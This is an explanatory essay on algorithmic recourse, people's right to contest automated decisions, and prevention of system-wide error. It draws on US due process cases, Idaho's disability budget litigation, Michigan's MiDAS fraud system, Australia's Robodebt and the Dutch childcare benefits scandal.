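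They compared recourse methods on simulated data, where they knew the true causes. One simulation predicted programmers' skill from their education and their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both the counterfactual method and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues only advised people to improve their GitHub profiles, for example by uploading more changes to their code. Almost nobody who followed this advice became more skilled. The new method, which considers only actions that affect the causes of skill, advised people to get a degree or gain experience. This advice worked but took more effort to follow, and producing it requires causal knowledge that lenders and employers rarely have.

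An applicant may be happy to get the loan by the easier route, and König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. But they object that advice that leads to gaming is unreliable. A lender that promises to honour it commits itself to approving people it expects to default. If the lender makes no promise, people may follow the advice and then find that the model has changed. In the simulations, people who followed the counterfactual or the earlier causal advice were unlikely to get a favourable decision from other, similarly accurate models trained on the same data. Advice aimed at real improvement remained almost as effective when the model changed.

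Recourse can cause the model to change. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a lender gives advice, people game the score (for example, by opening credit card accounts they do not need), and the model becomes less accurate. The lender then retrains it, and the old advice stops working. In the loan scheme, the city might raise the threshold to 22 after noticing that many people with exactly 20 points default. An applicant who had honestly paid off $2,000 to reach 20 would be refused again because of what other people did.

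To break the cycle, Avasarala and colleagues look for a model that stays the same when the lender retrains it on data from people who have already responded to it. They prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model if people do not respond too strongly. In their experiments on real and partly simulated credit data, models that took causes into account gave people less reason to game the score.

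Stability is a property of the whole model, but applicants want to know whether their own efforts will still count after an update. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) formally requires that advice that would have worked under the original model also work under the updated one, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed it. A lender could meet part of this concern by guaranteeing its terms until a stated date, as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose. But the guarantee would be expensive if most of the people who relied on it had improved their scores but not their ability to repay.

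### Recourse can make decisions less accurate

Even advice that improves people's real prospects can increase a lender's error rate. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, explain that the easiest action moves a person only just past the threshold, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

If a lender refuses ten applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying, it makes one mistake on average, because one of them would have repaid. Suppose the applicants then follow advice that raises their chance of repaying to 50%, the threshold for approval, and the lender approves them all. On average five will default, so the lender makes five mistakes instead of one. If the applicants had raised their scores without becoming more likely to repay, nine would default on average.

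In a simulated example, Fokkema and colleagues calculated that recourse would raise the error rate from about 10% to 31% if people really improved, and to 50% if they did not. Their main proof assumes that the original model is as accurate as possible and that wrongly approving someone is as bad as wrongly refusing them. Results on real data were mixed. With Wachter and colleagues' method on census data, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for gradient boosted trees. Error rates rose in most tests on the census and home equity data, and results on a third dataset were inconclusive.

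Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is "not reliably beneficial" and that researchers should rethink it, but the error rate is a narrow measure of benefit. In the example of the ten applicants, the advice raised the expected number of people able to repay from one to five. The five who defaulted might have been better off with a refusal, and the lender would have preferred to refuse them. The lender could reduce the harm by advising people to aim well above the threshold, for example at a point where 90% of borrowers repay, but this advice would be harder to follow.

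A lender could also cancel the effect of its own advice by raising the threshold. Suppose the city expects every refused applicant within eight points of the threshold to follow its advice. If it raises the threshold from 20 to 28, only people who already had at least 20 can reach it. The same people get loans as before, but those with scores between 20 and 27 now have to pay off debts or earn more first. The city gains if these efforts make them more likely to repay, but otherwise recourse has only given them extra work.

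### Why a deployer might withhold advice

Much of the research on recourse assumes that deployers will offer it. In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) examine whether deployers would benefit from doing so. In their mathematical model, a bank gains one unit for each approved customer who repays and loses one for each who defaults. The bank decides which refused applicants to advise. Some of those applicants share the advice with others, perhaps on an online forum, and some successful applicants share their own details. Each refused applicant then does whichever is easier: follow the advice, if they received any, or lie about their details to imitate someone the bank would approve. If both are too hard, they do nothing.

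Applicants who follow a bank's advice on how to qualify for a loan become more likely to repay, so the bank benefits. But each piece of advice also reveals a profile that barely qualifies, the easiest kind to imitate. Chen and colleagues show that a bank concerned only with its own returns will often withhold advice from most applicants, and sometimes from all of them. Honest applicants then have to make larger changes than necessary, and this burden often falls most heavily on disadvantaged groups.

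In simulations on datasets about law students, incomes and credit, as the bank advised more people, a smaller share of them followed the advice and a larger share lied. Subsidies did not remove this trend, but for any given number of people advised, they led more people to improve and fewer to lie. A subsidy pays part of the cost of following the advice but none of the cost of lying, so it makes honest improvement more attractive relative to lying. When the subsidy covered the full cost, almost everyone chose to improve. Smaller subsidies sometimes widened the gap between groups, because only people who were already close to qualifying could use them.

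Chen and colleagues set at random how difficult it was to improve or lie in each run, so their results show that a bank can have a reason to withhold advice, but not how often real banks do. The incentive to withhold it is also weaker where lying is difficult. A lender that checks debts against a credit report risks less by publishing a debt target than one that relies on what applicants report. Chen and colleagues leave open whether subsidies would be worth the expense. Still, their model gives a reason not to rely on voluntary recourse, because a deployer may profit from keeping people uninformed even when advice would help many of them.

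### Recourse takes the refusal as correct

All these methods start with the applicant's profile and search for changes that would lead to a favorable decision from a model. Some also adjust the model to discourage gaming or keep advice valid, but none checks whether the profile is accurate or whether the lender had a right to use a particular feature. König and colleagues therefore treat recourse and contestability as distinct goals.

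König and colleagues imagine a person who is refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with a high risk of Covid. Getting vaccinated might get them in, but it would not address their complaint that the organisers should not judge them by where they come from. A deployer that offers only this kind of advice may make its own mistake look like the person's failing. König and colleagues suggest also telling the person that the model would have predicted a lower risk for someone from another country. This would give them something to object to, though they would still need someone with the power to act on the objection.

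The same limit applies to recourse verification. Suppose all ten missed payments in the second applicant's file belong to someone else. The applicant's correct score is then 40 − 16 = 24, so they qualified for the loan all along. An auditor using the city's file would still conclude that no action could help them, because the auditor considers only what the applicant could change about themselves, and the mistake is in the city's records.

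## The case for a right to contest: lessons from due process

Due process, unlike recourse, allows that an official may have the facts wrong or have misapplied the rules, and it gives the person affected a chance to show this to someone who can change the result. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution bar the federal government and the states, respectively, from taking away anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Judges worked out what this means for state benefits in the 1970s, when caseworkers made the decisions, and have since had to apply the same rules to software.

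### What a hearing must contain

The leading case began with New Yorkers whose welfare payments the city had stopped or was about to stop. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs.

After the recipients sued, the city adopted a procedure for such disputes. A caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, and if a supervisor agreed that the payments should end, the city sent a letter giving its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could submit a written statement. If that official sided with the caseworker, the payments stopped immediately. The recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards, and received the missed payments if they won.

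In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the majority held that the hearing had to come first. People on welfare have nothing to live on while they wait, and the daily search for food and rent leaves them less able to fight the agency. The Court required the following before a state ends someone's payments:

- timely notice that details the reasons
- a chance to present evidence and arguments in person, and to question any witnesses against them
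- permission to bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original decision
- a decision based only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing
- a statement of the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it

The hearing can be less formal than a trial, and the decision-maker does not have to write a full legal opinion. But the Court insisted that recipients be able to speak for themselves, because many could not write well enough to make their case. It did not want caseworkers to present their case for them, since caseworkers had usually gathered the evidence against them.

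The Court found nothing wrong with the city's explanations. It thought a letter combined with a conversation was probably the most effective way to tell people why their payments were in doubt. The procedure failed because recipients could not appear before the official who made the final decision. Someone in DeJesus's position could have known exactly why the city was cutting him off without having any chance to answer in person.

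Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that states would have to keep paying people whom officials believed to be ineligible, including some who had committed fraud. The majority accepted that states would probably never recover those payments, but thought it worse to leave an eligible person with nothing.

### Weighing the cost of a safeguard

Six years later, the Court declined to extend this requirement to disability benefits. A worker named Eldridge had been receiving them for anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that he no longer seemed to be disabled and explained why. Eldridge wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back. The agency stood by its view, and his benefits stopped. He was entitled to a hearing afterwards, but people in his position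 waited more than a year for a decision.

Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that the Constitution required no earlier hearing. He set out three factors for courts to consider:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would require

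Powell thought Eldridge had less at stake than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits do not depend on poverty. The risk of error also seemed lower, because most cases relied on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing, and a claimant's representative could read the whole file. If a hearing had to come before benefits stopped, the government would have to hold more hearings and keep paying ineligible people in the meantime, and the money might come out of other claimants' benefits.

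The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Unions supporting Eldridge pointed out that 58.6% of appeals against reconsidered decisions succeeded. The government arrived at 3.3% by measuring successful appeals as a share of all denials and leaving out appeals won at an earlier, faster stage. By this method, everyone who did not appeal counts as correctly denied. Powell considered such statistics relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

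To see how the factors can be weighed against each other, suppose an agency uses software to make 100,000 decisions a year, 6% of them are wrong, and each error costs the person affected $3,000. Human review of every case would reduce the error rate to 4% and cost $40 a case.

errors avoided = 100,000 × (6% − 4%) = 2,000
harm avoided = 2,000 × $3,000 = $6 million
cost of review = 100,000 × $40 = $4 million

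On these figures the agency should add the review, and it would remain worthwhile up to a cost of $60 a case.

Courts do not decide due process cases with this kind of calculation, and they rarely have the figures for it. Powell wrote that financial cost alone does not settle the matter. He also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the officials who run a programme, a factor the calculation leaves out.

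The sum leaves out how the losses are distributed. An average loss of $3,000 could mean that 1,800 people lose $1,000 each and 200 people lose $21,000 each, and some of those 200 might lose their homes. If review cost $70 a case, an agency that relied on the total would drop it, even though those 200 people would suffer severe losses. The sum also leaves out dignity, which the Court in *Goldberg* counted among the purposes of welfare. An agency that refuses to hear someone treats them badly even if its decision is correct. Even with the review in place, 4,000 people a year would receive a wrong decision and need some way to challenge it.

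### Reasons serve the hearing

Powell described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it". Under this doctrine, the agency has to explain its reasons so that the person can answer them, and courts judge the explanation by whether it makes an answer possible.

This standard usually requires more detail about the person's record than about the formula. Suppose a city used the invented loan formula to stop an existing benefit. A letter stating that missed payments took 12 points off the score would be true but probably not enough. A list of the four payments, with dates and lenders, would let the person see that three were not theirs. They would need to know how the city chose its multipliers only if they wanted to challenge the formula itself.

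The reasons a decision-maker gives after the hearing have another purpose, which is to show that the decision rests on evidence the person had a chance to dispute and not on something in a file they never saw.

*Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on algorithms in the professions, describes some US privacy laws that let people see and correct the information others use to make decisions about them. The chapter treats this transparency as a way to secure fair inputs and an understandable result, not as a goal in itself.

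English judges have also linked reasons to the ability to challenge a decision, although English law recognises no general duty to give reasons. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to give life prisoners reasons when he departed from the judges' advice on their minimum terms. Without reasons, a prisoner could not tell whether the decision contained a mistake that a court could correct. This approach is flexible, but a person may have to go to court to find out whether anyone owes them an explanation.

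Vredenburgh's case for explanation is broader, since it also covers people who want to plan ahead or argue for different rules. Due process offers these people less, but it also requires the agency to listen to a person's reply and act on it if the person is right.

### Idaho's disability budgets

*K.W. v. Armstrong*, which began in 2012, tested these rules on an algorithm. Idaho pays for the care of adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. The programme then covered about 3,600 people. An assessor interviewed each of them and recorded their needs on a form, and software turned the answers into an annual budget. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted for the other items.

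Anyone could have checked this arithmetic, but according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, the state at first refused to disclose the formula and called it a trade secret. The participants' complaint, published by Courthouse News, alleged that Idaho had cut some budgets by as much as 42% without explaining why.

The state's letters listed several factors that might have affected a participant's budget. Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that this was too general because participants could not tell which factors had lowered their budgets. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* describes the order that followed, which stopped the cuts statewide. Idaho appealed, arguing among other things that a lower budget did not deprive participants of any property. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld extending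 the order to the whole group, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

No letter could have fixed the formula's defects. Winmill's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes how the state built it. Officials started with 3,512 participant records and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identification numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set, and one region of the state was substantially underrepresented.

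Idaho's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. The state had once let employees reconsider individual budgets, and 62% of budgets had gone up after reconsideration, but it had abolished this step. It had never checked whether the formula was cutting budgets arbitrarily.

The state replied that its sample was still large enough to be statistically valid and that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". Even if most people had enough, hundreds did not, and being able to appeal mattered a great deal to them.

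The district court found that most of them could not do so effectively. To win an increase, participants had to show they needed it for their "health and safety", which neither the law nor the state's rules defined. A programme manager used her own judgement and gave no reasons for refusals. Preparing for a hearing took many hours, and nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure that people without family or an advocate could appeal, the manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

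Participants also could not use the most important evidence, the booklet of about 20 pages in which the assessor scored their abilities. The assessor copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let participants look at the booklet but would not allow it at hearings, because a publisher owned the copyright and feared losing sales. Winmill applied the three factors from *Mathews* and concluded that the ban violated due process. He found that the booklet mattered greatly to the budget, that the risk of error was substantial, and that the state could protect the publisher by disclosing only the relevant pages under a confidentiality order.

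He also held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. He gave the state 90 days to produce four plans:

- to let participants see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in an appeal
- to find each participant a competent person who had committed to helping with the appeal
- to define "health and safety" and say what evidence would prove it
- to improve the formula and test it regularly

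The second plan goes beyond *Goldberg*, which only required states to allow a lawyer. Winmill wrote that "notice and an explanation will mean little" if a disabled person has to appeal alone. He also rejected the state's third attempt at a letter. For example, if an assessor recorded that someone had become better at dressing but had only heard this from another person, the letter had to reveal that. Otherwise the participant would not know what to dispute.

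Repairing the system has taken far longer than stopping the cuts. The state settled and agreed to replace the formula, but the publisher of the new assessment refused to let participants see its manual, even though it sold the manual on its website. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled in a *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) that the state could not withhold the manual from everyone who appealed. Without it, participants would see some of the inputs and the results, but the assessment would remain a "black box", and they could not show that an assessor had applied it wrongly. As an alternative, Dale suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual might help people appeal.

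The publisher would not work with Idaho on these terms, so the state had to look for another tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the state in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline and ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), officials were still choosing a replacement that September.

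In *About the KW Lawsuit*, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare promises to keep each participant's budget at its highest level since July 2011 until the new system is ready, and to pay trained helpers to assist with appeals. The right to contest worked for these people, but only because they could sue as a group with experienced lawyers. By 2016 the lawyers' work had cost more than $400,000, which the court ordered the state to pay. A participant disputing a budget alone would have had little chance of discovering the 2,779 unused records.

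### Teacher scores, care hours and prison sentences

Three other cases ended differently. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered software that rated teachers by comparing their students' improvement on tests with the improvement expected. The school district used the ratings to help decide whose contracts to end. A private company owned the software and kept its code secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate the scores. To correct an error in one teacher's score, the district would have to rerun the analysis, which could change everyone else's score.

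The judge rejected the teachers' claim that it was irrational to use the scores at all, but allowed their due process claim to go to trial. He added that a court could stop the district from basing dismissals on scores that nobody could check, without making the company reveal its code. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while the scores remained unverifiable, so no court reached a final decision on the due process claim.

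*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) concerned home care for people with disabilities. Nurses had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help each person needed. The state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire, and many people lost hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm because the state had probably not given the public proper notice of the new method. A lower court later barred the state from using the algorithm until the state had properly adopted it, and the state moved to a different system.

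The Arkansas ruling rests on a state law about how agencies make rules, not on the constitutional right to a hearing. The people affected won because officials had denied the public a say in the rule, which Vredenburgh would call a failure of representation. The lawsuit also revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours.

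Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison referred to his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS would not disclose how the tool weighed each factor. Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the accuracy of the scores, but he lost his case.

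In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge and upheld his sentence, because he could see his risk scores and check the answers and public records behind them, and because the sentencing judge had also relied on other evidence. But the court ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required future reports to carry warnings, including that the tool's weights are secret and that studies suggest it may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders.

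With access to the inputs, the loan applicant could have found the three missed payments that belonged to someone else, but not whether the city had deducted three points for each payment or, through a programming mistake, 30. The Wisconsin court accepted this limit because a judge was supposed to weigh the score against other evidence. The software set the Idaho budget directly, so an error that nobody could find would have decided the outcome. This distinction is reasonable if judges treat a score as one factor among many, but a written warning cannot ensure that they do.

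### What automation does to the two kinds of procedure

The legal scholar Danielle Citron anticipated these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008), which argues that automated systems combine two activities that US law keeps separate. Agencies make general rules after giving the public a chance to comment, and they apply those rules to individuals, who can ask for a hearing. Programmers may change a rule when they translate it into code, without any public process, and the computer then applies the changed rule to everyone. In Colorado, programmers put at least 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

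An ordinary hearing may not catch this kind of error, because the hearing officer sees one case at a time and may trust the computer too much (automation bias). Citron therefore proposes that systems keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She also argues that agencies should test their software before and after adopting it, and should not automate decisions that call for discretion. Citron seems to have foreseen the kind of failure that later occurred with Robodebt and Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud.

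Citron also thinks that courts should apply the *Mathews* factors differently to software. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that a claimant disputing a $3,000 loss asks for an expert to examine the agency's code, at a cost of $50,000. That is far too expensive for one case. But if the expert finds a fault that causes the same loss for 500 people a year, correcting it prevents $1.5 million in losses each year. The Idaho case was worth bringing for the same reason. This wider benefit depends on someone using what they learn from one appeal to correct other people's decisions, which the right to an individual hearing does not by itself require.

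### Four designs for a right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should establish an individual right to contest AI decisions, including those of private companies. They note that US proposals have concentrated on audits and impact assessments, while European law combines such measures with individual rights. They propose this right as a supplement to system-wide regulation.

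Kaminski and Urban then ask what the right should look like and identify four archetypes, which they illustrate with existing laws. The archetypes differ in two ways. A law can lay down a detailed procedure, or set a broad standard and leave the details to others. It can also focus on procedure, or also establish a substantive right, which entitles the person to a particular result if they prove certain things.

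| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | US notice-and-takedown system for online copyright | US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| Broad standard | Right to contest automated decisions in EU data protection law | EU "right to be forgotten" |

Under the copyright system, a platform removes material when it receives a valid complaint. The person who posted it can object, and the platform then restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The steps and deadlines are clear, but the platform does not have to determine who is right. The person who posted the material also has to wait for it to be restored, even if the complaint was mistaken.

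The credit billing law defines what counts as a billing error on a credit card statement and requires the card company to correct it. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The company has to acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within 90, and it cannot try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

The right to be forgotten lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them, for instance because the information is no longer relevant. This gives people a substantive claim, but search companies have had to work out much of the procedure themselves. The EU's right to contest automated decisions is even less specific, because it does not spell out how the deployer must handle a challenge or when the person should win.

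For an error like the one in the loan scheme, the billing model looks best. Whether a missed payment belongs to the applicant is a factual question that the city can settle by a deadline, and the applicant should not bear the consequences in the meantime. Detailed rules are less suited to unanticipated objections, such as that the formula penalizes debt too heavily. A broad standard leaves room for such objections, but it also lets the deployer decide how seriously to take them. A law could combine the two, with fixed deadlines for disputes about records and more open-ended human review for disputes about the decision rule.

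A right to contest would cost money, and some deployers adopt AI to avoid this kind of individual attention. The *Mathews* factors are a sensible guide to when to require a full hearing. A person who loses a home or a livelihood has a much stronger claim to one than someone who sees the wrong advertisement, and deployers can handle many simple corrections without a hearing.

### Where due process stops

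The constitutional right covers only some of the decisions that AI systems make. It applies only when the government deprives someone of liberty or property. A benefit counts as property if the law entitles everyone who meets the conditions to receive it. The Idaho participants already had such a benefit, and the Houston teachers had contracts.

The loan applicant is in a weaker position, even though a city runs the scheme. If the rules leave officials free to refuse a qualified applicant, the applicant has no entitlement for the city to take away. Even if the rules require officials to approve every qualified applicant, the US Supreme Court has never squarely held that people applying for a benefit have the same protection as people already receiving it. The city might therefore have to hold a hearing before cancelling a benefit because of someone else's missed payments, but not before refusing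 a loan for the same reason.

A private bank that made the same mistake would owe the applicant nothing under the Due Process Clause, and neither would the employers who rejected Kyle Behm over his personality test. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a position statement from a US digital rights group, calls for due process for everyone subject to automated decisions, including decisions by landlords, employers and insurers. Extending due process to private decisions in the United States would take legislation. Congress has given people a right to dispute errors in their credit card bills and credit files, but no general federal statute lets them contest private AI decisions.

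The case for extending the right to private decisions is strong where the consequences are as serious as those of a public decision and the person cannot easily go elsewhere. The right is harder to apply to hiring, because an employer that has filled its only vacancy cannot reverse one applicant's rejection without taking the job from another. The employer could still correct the record, reconsider the applicant for the next vacancy or pay compensation. A statute would have to specify which of these remedies the applicant could claim, since the welfare cases, where an agency can simply restore payments, offer little guidance.

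## The case for prevention: individual rights come too late

A successful appeal corrects one decision. In the invented loan scheme, the applicant can get their own file corrected, but if the city keeps matching records by name alone, it will make the same mistake with the next person who has a common name. Advocates of prevention argue that when one rule decides thousands of cases, the duty to test, limit or abandon a system must come before anyone's right to complain about it.

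Their main concern is system-wide error, where the rule itself or the way a system handles data gives everyone in the same position the same wrong result. An individual error, such as a clerk mistyping one applicant's income, harms one person, and an appeal can correct it.

### Appeals as quality control

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw developed this argument in the 1970s from US disability benefits, when people still decided the claims. Courts had given claimants hearings partly because they expected hearings to make decisions more accurate. Mashaw argued that accuracy in a mass programme depends mainly on how the agency manages its everyday decisions, most of which no judge sees. The appeals were also inconsistent. In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw writes that a neutral observer might think the system "wildly out of control", and notes that some judges granted benefits far more often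 than others and that federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the denials that reached them.

A random sample of an agency's decisions is a better guide to its error rate than appeals are. People who appeal may differ from those who don't, and nobody appeals against a benefit they received by mistake. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the two sides had no random check of the agency's decisions, so they had to estimate its error rate from appeals, and their figures were far apart.

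### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had received unemployment benefits. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When the system found a discrepancy between a person's claim and their employer's records, it sent the person a questionnaire, which they had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. The system could not determine what a person had intended, but if they missed the deadline, it recorded that they had intentionally committed fraud. If they replied, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if they had also said that any mistake was unintentional.

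Some of the discrepancies were not real. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and a consultant had advised the agency to spread them evenly when it had no better information. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Spreading those wages evenly would give $500 a week for the whole quarter, so they would appear to have been working while claiming.

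The agency then sent notices demanding repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid people, but not why it thought they had lied. People had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. Many learned of the accusation only after the deadline, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. The agency then took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

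One of them, Patti Jo Cahoo, had stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the system posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she did not answer. A year later the agency demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and neglected letters in her account because she was no longer seeking benefits. She may have been careless, but failing to answer a questionnaire is not evidence of fraud.

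The state later reviewed all the fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015, which involved 49,910 people. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, and nobody had appealed another 62,784. The table shows what the reviewers found in the unappealed cases.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases without an appeal | Share the state reversed |
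|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply about 44,000 false findings of fraud that nobody had appealed. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone, so they may have owed a repayment but not the penalty. Involving an investigator helped, but not enough. Staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the computer.

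People who did appeal usually won. State auditors found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge. Even as its own judges rejected the agency's rules case by case, the agency kept using them.

The agency's director switched off the automatic findings in August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. An agency lawyer testified that he had advised against the fraud rules earlier but his advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. In November 2015, the U.S. Department of Labor concluded that the practice had violated federal regulations. The review of past cases became part of a 2017 settlement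 with people who had sued the agency, and Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy found by a computer.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June while his protest was still pending. In September 2015, three weeks after he sued, the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money. He continued the lawsuit on behalf of everyone in his position. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can claim money from the state for a violation of their due process rights if no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have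 kept an older test for awarding damages, and would have refused them in this case.

The state refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Compensation reached far fewer people. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people had to act within six months of first losing money, which excluded anyone whose first loss came before 9 March 2015. A judge approved a $20 million settlement of the case in January 2024. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 claimed. After fees, they shared about $13.2 million, or roughly $4,100 each. The claimants were about 8% of the 40,000 people the agency had originally thought were affected.

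The agency continued to collect money too early during the pandemic, when it ordered people to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests and appeals. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025) announced a $55 million settlement of a second class action, this one over the pandemic collections, which affected more than 23,000 workers.

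### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also treated uneven earnings as steady by spreading annual income across fortnights. It looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need payslips several years old to disprove a debt. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

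A simple check could have exposed the flaw in Robodebt. The statistician Noel Cressie pointed out that the algorithm should have produced credits as well as debts. In Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, he adds that people would have stopped the scheme almost immediately if they had checked real cases.

People could ask the department to reconsider a debt and then appeal to a tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging and several inquiries by oversight bodies. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department did not appeal its losses to the higher level, where the rulings would have been public. People who won had their own debts cleared, but the department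 kept sending the same notices to other people.

The same thing nearly happened in court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced it to zero, which left the judge with little to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case after the government dropped her debt too, and that November the government conceded that the debt had been unlawful. It also announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the scheme had been under heavy public criticism since the end of 2016.

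A class action followed, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, then uncovered material that led to a second settlement. The Federal Court of Australia approved it on 23 June 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Only the roughly 125,000 claimants who registered by 6 March 2026 will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

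### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the office demanded the whole year's benefit back. Suppose a family received €10,000, owed the childcare provider another €2,000, and could prove it had paid only €1,500 of that. The tax office would demand the full €10,000 back because €500 was unproven.

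From 2013, a risk model trained on past cases helped choose which families to check by scoring each application for the risk of errors. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave them no reasons for a score. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority called this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The model made some families more likely than others to face a ruinous rule, though it did not set the size of their debts.

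Parents could object to the tax office and then go to court. The tax office often took far longer than the law allowed to decide objections, and it refused many parents an affordable payment plan because it had labelled them as fraudulent or grossly negligent. Parents who reached the highest administrative court, the Council of State, usually lost, because for years, until October 2019, the court accepted that the law required full repayment.

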